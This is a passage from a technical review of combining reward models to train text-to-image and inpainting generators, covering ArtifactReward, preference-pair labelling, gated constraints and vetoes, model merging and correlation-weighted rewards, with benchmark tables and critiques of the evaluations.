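| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

With 202 pairs, random scoring would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57. HPSv2 and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while Aesthetic Score and MANIQA seem to score the defective pictures higher. The detector and ORM tie on more than 70% of pairs because they still count a bent racket as a racket. When they do separate a pair, they are right about three quarters of the time.

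Combining HPSv2 with the detector can't make up for this. Suppose we use the detector for the 59 pairs it separates and HPSv2, at its usual accuracy, for the other 143. The combination would be right on about 61% of pairs, barely more than the detector alone and less than ImageReward alone. In terms of the variance formula, both scores lack the same component, and averaging them doesn't restore it.

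HPSv2 also has more influence in training than its narrow range suggests when the detector scores pictures equally. In one pair for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", the detector gives both pictures 0.4, while HPSv2 gives the clean picture 0.329 and the defective one 0.336. If these scores were averaged and the group contained only pictures like these two, standardizing would make the 0.007 gap count as much as a large one, and the update would favour the defective picture. This may help explain why the pictures remained over-saturated after Hong and colleagues added the detector.

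The totals don't show whether the scorers fail on the same pairs. ImageReward and UnifiedReward both do better than chance, and together they might do better still if they fail on different pairs. Hong and colleagues didn't train a generator on that combination.

### A scorer for the missing quality

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled pictures. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic defects. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Training changes only the wording of the question, not the model's parameters. A program collects the pictures that the current wording gets wrong, uses a language model to diagnose the mistakes and propose new wordings, and keeps the wordings that fit the labels best. One resulting instruction mentions irregular lighting,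 object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on 2, for an accuracy of 0.80. If any of those pairs were among the pictures used to choose the wording, that figure is too high.

The table shows the results of training with it alongside other rewards. The last column gives the sum of the smaller generator's two ratings on LMM4LMM, a benchmark on which two fine-tuned models rate visual quality and match with the prompt. The T2I-R1 row refers to Jiang and colleagues' setup.

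| Rewards in training | WISE, 1 billion parameters | WISE, 7 billion | LMM4LMM, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.911 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.931 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.960 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.977 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.985 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.380 | 0.488 | 0.955 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.382 | 0.494 | 0.975 |
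| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.396 | 0.512 | **0.998** |
| HPSv2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.401 | 0.523 | 0.993 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.516 | 0.984 |
| T2I-R1 and ArtifactReward | **0.404** | **0.535** | 0.992 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised all three results in every setting. On WISE, the average gain was 0.027 for the smaller generator and 0.023 for the larger one.

Adding a reward could help simply because it makes the ensemble larger, or because it covers something the others miss. Comparing ensembles of equal size helps separate these two effects. For the smaller generator on WISE, ArtifactReward paired with any one other reward did at least as well as HPSv2 with the detector, though two of the three margins are too small to matter. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, HPSv2 with the detector beats all three pairs that include ArtifactReward on WISE, and two of the three on LMM4LMM.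 A pair that covers defects is therefore not always better than one that covers appearance and the presence of objects.

The range of qualities the rewards measure explains the results better than the number of rewards does. HPSv2 and the detector work well together because each measures qualities the other doesn't. T2I-R1 adds a question-based scorer to these two, which improves the WISE score for the smaller generator but leaves the other two results almost unchanged. The combination of HPSv2, the detector and ArtifactReward beats T2I-R1 in all three columns, although T2I-R1 has at least as many rewards. A cleaner test, which Hong and colleagues didn't run, would add a second preference reward, such as PickScore, to HPSv2 and compare the result with adding a scorer for a different quality.

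A reward that measures a quality may have too little influence on the total score. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ArtifactReward gives the clean picture 0.79 and the defective one 0.44. ORM gives the clean picture 0.60 and the defective one 1.00, and HPSv2 also scores the defective picture higher. The detector gives both the same score. With all four scores weighted equally, the defective picture has the higher total, 2.63 to 2.52.

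### How much the automated judge decides

WISE combines three GPT-4o ratings, weighting consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetic quality at 0.1. The apparent benefit of ArtifactReward depends on these weights. The table shows how the ratings changed when ArtifactReward was added to HPSv2 and the detector.

| Rating | Change, 1 billion parameters | Change, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
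| Consistency | +0.015 | −0.001 |
| Realism | +0.096 | +0.077 |
| Aesthetic quality | −0.075 | −0.088 |
| WISE's weighted total | +0.022 | +0.006 |
| Equal weights | +0.012 | −0.004 |

Realism improves the most, while attractiveness falls. This pattern would make sense if ArtifactReward suppresses exaggerated colour, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the user. With equal weights, the larger generator would have come out slightly worse.

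ArtifactReward and GPT-4o's realism rating also measure nearly the same thing in nearly the same way, since both use a vision-language model to detect signs that a picture is unrealistic. Training could raise the realism rating partly by removing only the defects that such models detect. The gains on LMM4LMM are somewhat reassuring because it uses different judges, but those are also learned models. A blind comparison by people would be better evidence. The benchmark tables also don't report the variation between repeated training runs, so small gaps between combinations are weak evidence of a real difference.

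### Reward models as labellers of training pairs

Reward models can also label data before training begins. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) and its 2026 extension, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, do this for inpainting. For each prompt and masked image, the original generator produced 16 candidates, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimization then trained the generator to make the best candidate more likely relative to the worst.

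This method gives the generator less opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors than the group method does, because all the pairs come from the original generator and the scorer doesn't rate new pictures during training. The generator can still learn a bias from the pairs. If the preferred pictures are consistently brighter, for example, it can learn to make brighter pictures.

The studies compared nine public scorers with an ensemble that averages their rankings, using two inpainting generators and two benchmarks. GPT-4 rated the results out of 100, with 40 points for aesthetic quality and 30 each for structure and match with the prompt. The table gives GPT-4's ratings for some of the labellers.

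| Labeller | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | **84.7** | **68.2** |
| PickScore | **82.7** | **59.6** | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

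The ensemble came second in three of the four tests and sixth in the other, behind five single scorers. Its average over the four, 73.3, was about the same as PickScore's 73.4, but it never trailed the best labeller by more than 0.6 points, while PickScore trailed by up to 1.1 and HPSv2 by up to 2.8. PickScore suited BrushNet, which already produced vivid pictures, while HPSv2 suited the plainer output of FLUX.1 Fill. A developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a generator loses little by using the ensemble, but one who can test the scorers may do slightly better with a single one.

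The ensemble did better when the public scorers were used for evaluation, coming first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons with BrushNet. But those scorers were also part of the ensemble, so the evaluation was partly circular. The HPSv2 results show the risk of relying on such scores. As the number of candidates or training examples grew, the public scorers gave the HPSv2-trained generators higher and higher ratings, while GPT-4's ratings dropped markedly in the later stages. The ensemble held up better as the data grew.

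VQAScore, the strongest scorer in several tests of faithfulness, was no better than random choice as a labeller. The studies attribute this to its simple yes-or-no question. The task may also contribute, since a faithfulness scorer can barely distinguish between candidates if most already show the requested object, and GPT-4's ratings give the most points to aesthetic quality.

### Refining the inpainting ensemble

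*Follow-Your-Preference++* reports that the ensemble was still vulnerable to reward hacking and tests several changes, with GPT-4 as the judge on BrushBench. The ensemble's scores in the first row are higher than in the previous table because these runs used tuned training settings.

| Version of the ensemble | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of all nine | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
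| Weighted by GPT-4's earlier ratings | 83.5 | **89.2** |
| Calibrated training target | **83.7** | 88.5 |

Removing VQAScore improved the result for both generators, as expected if a weak scorer with equal weight mostly adds noise. The weighted version is partly circular, because GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the final ratings. For FLUX.1 Fill, the earlier ratings of the nine generators trained with one scorer each were within about 2% of one another on each benchmark. If the weights were proportional to these ratings, the weighted average was almost the same as the plain one, yet the final rating rose by 1.6 points. Small changes to the training pairs, or chance differences between runs, may therefore matter as much as the choice of scorers.

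Standard training treats every pair of candidates alike, while the calibrated version uses the rankings to set a target for how far apart the two should be. For each scorer, a candidate's value is the share of the other candidates that it beats. The ensemble averages these shares, which gives the same order as the average rank. If the preferred candidate has an average rank of 2 out of 16 and the other has 15, the values are 0.93 and 0.07, a gap of 0.87. If the scorers disagree and the average ranks are 6 and 11, the gap is only 0.33. Disagreement therefore leads to a smaller training change without a separate variance penalty.

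This does not protect against a preference that all the scorers share. The study found that the calibrated version amplified shared biases, so the study gave more weight to CLIP and another general image–text model to offset them.

GPT-4, which judged these results, agreed with human raters 86% of the time on 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. It was only slightly more accurate than some of the scorers it was judging, so gaps of half a point between labellers could easily reflect its biases. Volunteers preferred the ensemble-trained generators to earlier inpainting methods, but they didn't compare them with generators trained on a single scorer.

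### Training the prompt writer

A developer can also use the rewards to train a language model that rewrites the prompt, leaving the generator unchanged. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave equal weight to ImageReward and a score from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that judged image quality and how well the image matched the prompt. Two further rewards checked the format of the output and kept the rewritten prompt between 15 and 77 tokens. The team scaled the components to equal variance before adding them.

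With the generator FLUX.1, the rewritten prompts raised the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.76. Most of the gain came from prompts about position, where the score rose from 0.18 to 0.62, while counting rose only from 0.75 to 0.77. The same rewriter also improved two generators it hadn't been trained with, raising Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.69 to 0.75 and PixArt-Σ from 0.54 to 0.62, so the gains probably didn't depend mainly on a quirk of FLUX.1. However, the training prompts followed templates adapted from GenEval, though with different objects.

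Reward hacking is more limited here because training changes only a short text prompt, not how the generator draws a hand or a racket. For the same reason, training can't fix defects in how these are drawn, except by finding prompts that avoid them. The GenEval gains don't show how much the second reward contributed. Reinforcement learning on the same rewards reached 0.72 without the preliminary supervised stage and 0.76 with it, so part of the improvement came from the training procedure.

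## Gates, vetoes and merged models in place of a plain sum

Most of the training recipes described so far add their rewards together, so a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another. If a picture is striking enough, its preference score can offset a missing object. Normalization gives the rewards equal influence but doesn't prevent this. A sum also applies every reward to every prompt. A penalty for unrequested additions makes sense for "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", but it also lowers the score of a "cat in red moccasins" image that includes a setting, even though the user left the setting open.

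A plain sum can still work when two rewards are on a common scale. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training FLUX.1 Dev on the normalized sum of PickScore and a faithfulness checklist raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. A later recipe from the same group keeps this sum but adds rules for when a reward counts.

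### The four signals

Ban, Hsu and colleagues describe the recipe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work at Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pictures from two unnamed generators. In their main experiments, they train FLUX.2 Dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters.

The first signal is a preference reward from either PickScore or the team's own Arena reward model. The Arena model adds a scoring layer to a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and was trained on about 5 million leaderboard votes. The second signal is a faithfulness reward, the share of "yes" answers on a checklist of requested content like the one in *Arena-T2I Hard*, with an average of 18 questions per prompt.

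The third signal, a constraint reward, uses another checklist to look for things that shouldn't be in the image, such as scenery behind a logo. A language model labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and a gate applies the constraint reward only to strict prompts, which make up 31% of the 10,000 training prompts. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand. They agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. But they judged 20 of the 120 prompts it had called strict to be neutral or open, so the gate still lets some unwarranted penalties through.

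The last signal comes from two detectors for faults that the team had found in an earlier version of the trained generator. One detects garbled lettering. The other applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style, and checks whether the picture looks more photographic than one the untouched generator made for the same prompt. If either detector finds a fault, a veto cancels the picture's preference reward, provided that reward is positive.

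For each picture, the program first normalizes the preference, faithfulness and constraint scores over the current batch, which gives z_pref, z_faith and z_constr. It then calculates

vetoed preference = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0)

R = vetoed preference + z_faith + g · z_constr

Here g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Two more steps turn the total R into a training weight t between 0 and 1:

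A = (R − average R for the prompt) / (standard deviation of R in the batch)

t = ½ + ½ · clip(A/5), where clip limits its input to the range from −1 to 1

The update moves the generator towards the picture if t is above ½ and away from it if t is below ½.

### One picture through the formulas

One of the team's evaluation prompts is for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The prompt is strict, with 16 faithfulness questions and five constraint questions.

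Suppose the generator produces a glossy, photorealistic mandala without cassettes. The image passes 13 of the 16 faithfulness questions. It fails the ones about whether there are cassettes, whether they are part of the mandala (which depends on there being any), and whether the image is black-and-white line art. It also fails two of the constraint questions, one about the mandala's contents and one about the colouring-book style. The preference score and the batch statistics in the table are invented.

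| Reward | Score | Batch average | Batch standard deviation | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 3.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | +1.50 |
| Faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.07 | −1.25 |
| Constraint | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The preference and faithfulness rewards alone add up to 0.25. If the pictures for this prompt average a total of 0, this one is above average, and training would encourage it despite the missing cassettes. Because the prompt is strict, the constraint reward also counts and lowers the total to −0.75. The photorealism detector then removes the preference reward of 1.50, which leaves R = −2.25. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in the batch, A is −1.5 and t is 0.35, so the update moves the generator away from this picture.

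The veto can at most cancel a picture's positive preference score. If the detector is instead added to the sum as a fourth reward, normalization gives a positive score to every picture that passes the check whenever others in the batch fail. The generator can then earn reward just by satisfying the detector, for example by avoiding lettering altogether. Under the veto, cancelling one picture's reward still slightly improves the standing of the others, because training subtracts the average for the prompt. Ban and colleagues' claim that their veto never rewards a picture for avoiding a fault is therefore nearly, but not strictly, true.

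### Win rates over the untouched generator

To test the recipe, the team generated images for 1,000 prompts from leaderboard users and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare each image with one from the unmodified FLUX.2 Dev. Each pair was judged in both orders, and a split verdict counted as half a win, so a generator equal to the original would score 50%. The team then repeated the comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

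| Training rewards | Arena reward model, Gemini judge | Arena reward model, GPT judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness alone | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| The same, with the constraint on all prompts | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| The same, with the constraint on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
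| Gated constraint, detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Gated constraint, detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Two trained generators averaged | **66.0** | **57.2** | **62.6** | **62.3** |

(Faithfulness alone uses no preference reward, so its figures repeat.)

Adding faithfulness to preference helped in all four columns, by 2 to 14 points. The gated constraint then added 5.3 points in the first column and 7.4 in the last, but only 0.4 in each of the other two. (The paper's text gives gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points with the Gemini judge, which don't match its table.) Without the gate, the constraint reward clearly helped only in the first column, and with PickScore it did worse than no constraint at all. These results therefore support the gate more strongly than the constraint reward itself.

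The detectors worked 9 to 17 points better as a veto than as an added reward. But the generator trained without detectors did slightly better than the one trained with the veto in three of the four columns. These results show how to include a detector without doing harm, but they don't show that including one improves the overall win rate.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. The team trained each version only once, so the 95% intervals of about ±2.5 points reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. The team also chose the best of five checkpoints for each version on the same 1,000 prompts. If five equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the best would look about 1.5 points better than it was. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all five were tested on the same prompts.

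A further test used 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, with the checkpoints already chosen. The constraint reached 56.3% with the gate and 49.9% without it, and the detectors reached 56.3% as a veto and 46.7% as a reward, so the gate and the veto kept their advantages on new prompts. But preference and faithfulness alone reached 55.6%, only 0.7 points below the version with the gated constraint.

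The two judges also rank some versions differently. With the gated constraint, Gemini rates the generator trained on the Arena reward model higher than the one trained on PickScore (64.2% to 58.1%), while GPT-5.4 rates the PickScore generator higher (61.1% to 56.1%). Gemini models also wrote the checklists and labelled the prompts as strict or open, so a Gemini judge may share some of their errors.

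The same disagreement appeared with Ideogram 4, a 9.3-billion-parameter generator. All its training runs included an extra reward for legible text, because training without it damaged the lettering. When trained with the Arena reward model and the checklist, the generator won 40.1% of comparisons against the original according to Gemini and 57.9% according to GPT-5.4. With the gated constraint, both judges preferred the trained generator, at 55.3% and 62.3%.

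### A weak baseline that summed preference rewards

Ban and colleagues also tested the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT, the training method they use. The recipe optimizes a weighted combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. It won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4. The low win rates may result from summing similar scorers, since all three use CLIP's design.

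But the recipe differed in several other ways. It ran in five stages of 30 steps. The second stage added GenEval's object checks, the fourth added a text-recognition reward, and both added other prompts. The recipe had neither the Arena reward model nor a checklist for the users' own prompts. PickScore alone reached 46.1% with the Gemini judge, so something in the staged recipe did considerable harm, but the experiment can't separate the effect of summing the rewards from the effects of the choice of scorers, the changing prompts or the schedule. A direct test would keep the prompts and schedule fixed and change only how the same rewards are combined.

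### Averaging the trained generators

The best version in the table combines two generators instead of two scores. Both started from FLUX.2 Dev and trained on the gated constraint, one without detectors and the other with the veto. Training left the original parameters W fixed and learned a correction to them, ΔW. The merged generator uses the average of the two corrections:

W + ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂

It needs no further training and takes no longer to produce a picture than a single generator does.

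The generator trained with the veto and the one trained without detectors had different strengths. Faithfulness accounted for 16% of the first generator's wins and 9% of the second's, and clean lettering for 9% and 3%. Of the 1,000 prompts, the version with the veto clearly lost to the original generator on 234 and the version without detectors on 204, with 92 prompts in common. If the losses had been independent, about 48 prompts would have overlapped, so the two shared more failures than expected by chance but still failed mostly on different prompts. The merged generator won 56.0% of comparisons on prompts where only the version without detectors had lost, 39.7% where only the version with the veto had lost, and 30.4% where both had lost.

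Averaging parameters can help by itself, whatever the rewards, so the team also merged two checkpoints from the same training run. With the Arena reward model and the Gemini judge, this control reached 64.4%, against 66.0% for the merger of two recipes. That gap is small, and the two mergers used different formulas. Each correction is a product of two narrow matrices, B and A. The control averaged these matrices separately, which gives

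¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging the matrices separately includes products that belong to neither checkpoint, while the merger of two recipes averaged the corrections exactly. With PickScore, both mergers averaged the matrices separately, and combining two recipes won by 62.6% to 56.1%. This fairer comparison better supports the idea that different rewards produce usefully different generators.

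### Ratings from people

Leaderboard users also compared the trained generators with others in blind tests. FLUX.2 Dev's rating rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1190 with the gated constraint and to 1202 ± 13 after merging. On the standard Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4, trained with the gated constraint but without detectors or merging, rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13, which corresponds to winning about 53%. If the margins are 95% intervals, FLUX.2 Dev's total gain is clear, but Ideogram 4's is only just distinguishable from zero.

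These votes are the best evidence that the recipe improves what people see, since they don't depend on an automated judge. But the team didn't enter a version trained on preference and faithfulness alone, so we can't tell from the votes how much the gate contributed. The 12-point gain from merging is also within the margins of error.

Arena Intelligence supplied the votes that trained the reward model, the prompts for training and testing, and the leaderboard that rated the results. Blind voting limits favouritism, but the generator learned from the choices of much the same population that later judged it. People who use image generators for other purposes may value the changes less.

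### A better preference reward

Another way to improve training is to train the preference reward model on more data. Ban and colleagues took checkpoints of the Arena reward model from different stages of its training and used each in the recipe with the gated constraint. The table gives win rates as judged by Gemini.

| Votes used to train the Arena reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
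| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| all, about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The increase of 10.5 points is twice the gain from adding the gated constraint in the same setting. Two thirds of those 10.5 points came from the first tenfold increase in votes. Each win rate comes from one training run, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain.

A better preference reward still doesn't replace the other rewards. The Arena reward model trained on all its votes reached only 50.7% when used alone, while the version trained on 10,000 votes reached 53.7% when combined with the faithfulness and constraint rewards. With the gated constraint, the GPT-5.4 judge preferred the generator trained on PickScore, which learned from about a tenth as many choices, so the advantage of more votes may depend partly on the judge.

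### Weights that follow conflicts between requests

Gates and vetoes deal mainly with conflicts between appearance and faithfulness to the prompt. Different parts of one prompt can also conflict, because a generator may tend to lose one object when it gets another right. Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, change the weights in the sum to counter this. They use a separate reward for each object, attribute, count or relation that the prompt requests.

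For every prompt, the generator makes 16 pictures, and the program calculates how strongly each pair of rewards correlates across them. Let a_k be the average correlation of reward k with the others. Its weight is then

w_k = exp((1 − a_k)/T) / Σ exp((1 − a_n)/T), with the sum over all rewards n

where the temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. The team got its best results with T = 0.5. Suppose a prompt asks for graffiti style, a spider and three hammers. If style and spider correlate at 0.6, style and hammers at −0.4, and spider and hammers at −0.2, the average correlations are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The weights are then about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. The hammers get the most weight because pictures that show them tend to lack something else. The program normalizes each reward separately, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO, before applying these weights.

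On ConceptMix, a benchmark with up to eight concepts per prompt, the method raised the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium pictures with every concept right from 26.7% to 39.1%. Training with normalized rewards on a standard set of prompts gave 27.1%, new training prompts raised this to 35.3%, and the reweighting added only the last 3.8 points. The reweighting raised the average share of correct concepts less, from 79.9% to 81.3%, which fits the method's aim of getting the requested things into the same picture. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the pictures.

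These weights can favor a noisy reward, because a low correlation can come from noise as well as conflict. Suppose three rewards correlate with one another at 0.5 and a fourth is random. The random one has an average correlation of zero and the others 0.33, so with T = 0.5 it gets nearly twice the weight of each of the others. The correlations themselves are also noisy in small groups. For two unrelated rewards, the standard error is about 0.26 with 16 pictures and about 0.38 with eight. Wi and colleagues found that reducing the group from 16 pictures to eight lowered the ConceptMix score from 39.2% to 29.3%, and that training collapsed completely with four. Normalization is also less reliable in small groups, so the noisy correlations may not be the only cause.

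None of the training rewards measured overall appeal. The trained generator scored lower than the original on Aesthetic Score, DeQA, PickScore and HPSv2, but higher on ImageReward, UnifiedReward and HPSv3. The comparison doesn't include a version with equal weights, so it can't show whether the reweighting caused this mixed result. The scores also leave it unclear whether people would prefer the trained generator's pictures. Adding a preference reward and a gate like the one Ban and colleagues use might help ensure that they do.

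### Separate scorers for attributes and relations

The earlier *IterComp* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained separate reward models for three compositional demands, namely attributes, spatial relations and non-spatial relations. Three experts ranked images from six generators on each demand, which gave 52,500 pairs for training the three models on top of BLIP. The paper then fine-tuned SDXL on the sum of the three scores. Because each model had learned from judgments about one demand, a missing attribute was less likely to be overlooked than in an overall judgment, but a high score on one demand could still make up for a low score on another.

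The process ran for three rounds. After each round, the team added the generator's new images to the dataset, and the reward models ranked them against the old ones. This keeps the reward models' training data current with the generator's output. But it also trains the models on their own rankings, so an error they share could grow from round to round.

IterComp raised SDXL's average over six T2I-CompBench categories from 0.444 to 0.555, compared with 0.464 after fine-tuning on ImageReward. Forty-one participants also favoured IterComp's pictures over those of other generators. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the three reward models with one trained on all the rankings, so the gain could come from the new data or the repeated rounds as much as from using three models. The rankings also used prompts from the benchmark, 1,000 for each of the two kinds of relation.

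Later tests by Wi and colleagues suggest that the improvement was narrower than it first appeared. In their evaluation, IterComp averaged 0.479 on the same six categories, against 0.406 for SDXL, a gain about two thirds as large as the original. On GenEval2, IterComp met slightly more of the individual requirements than SDXL (53.0% against 50.1%) but scored lower on whole prompts (8.5 against 9.1).
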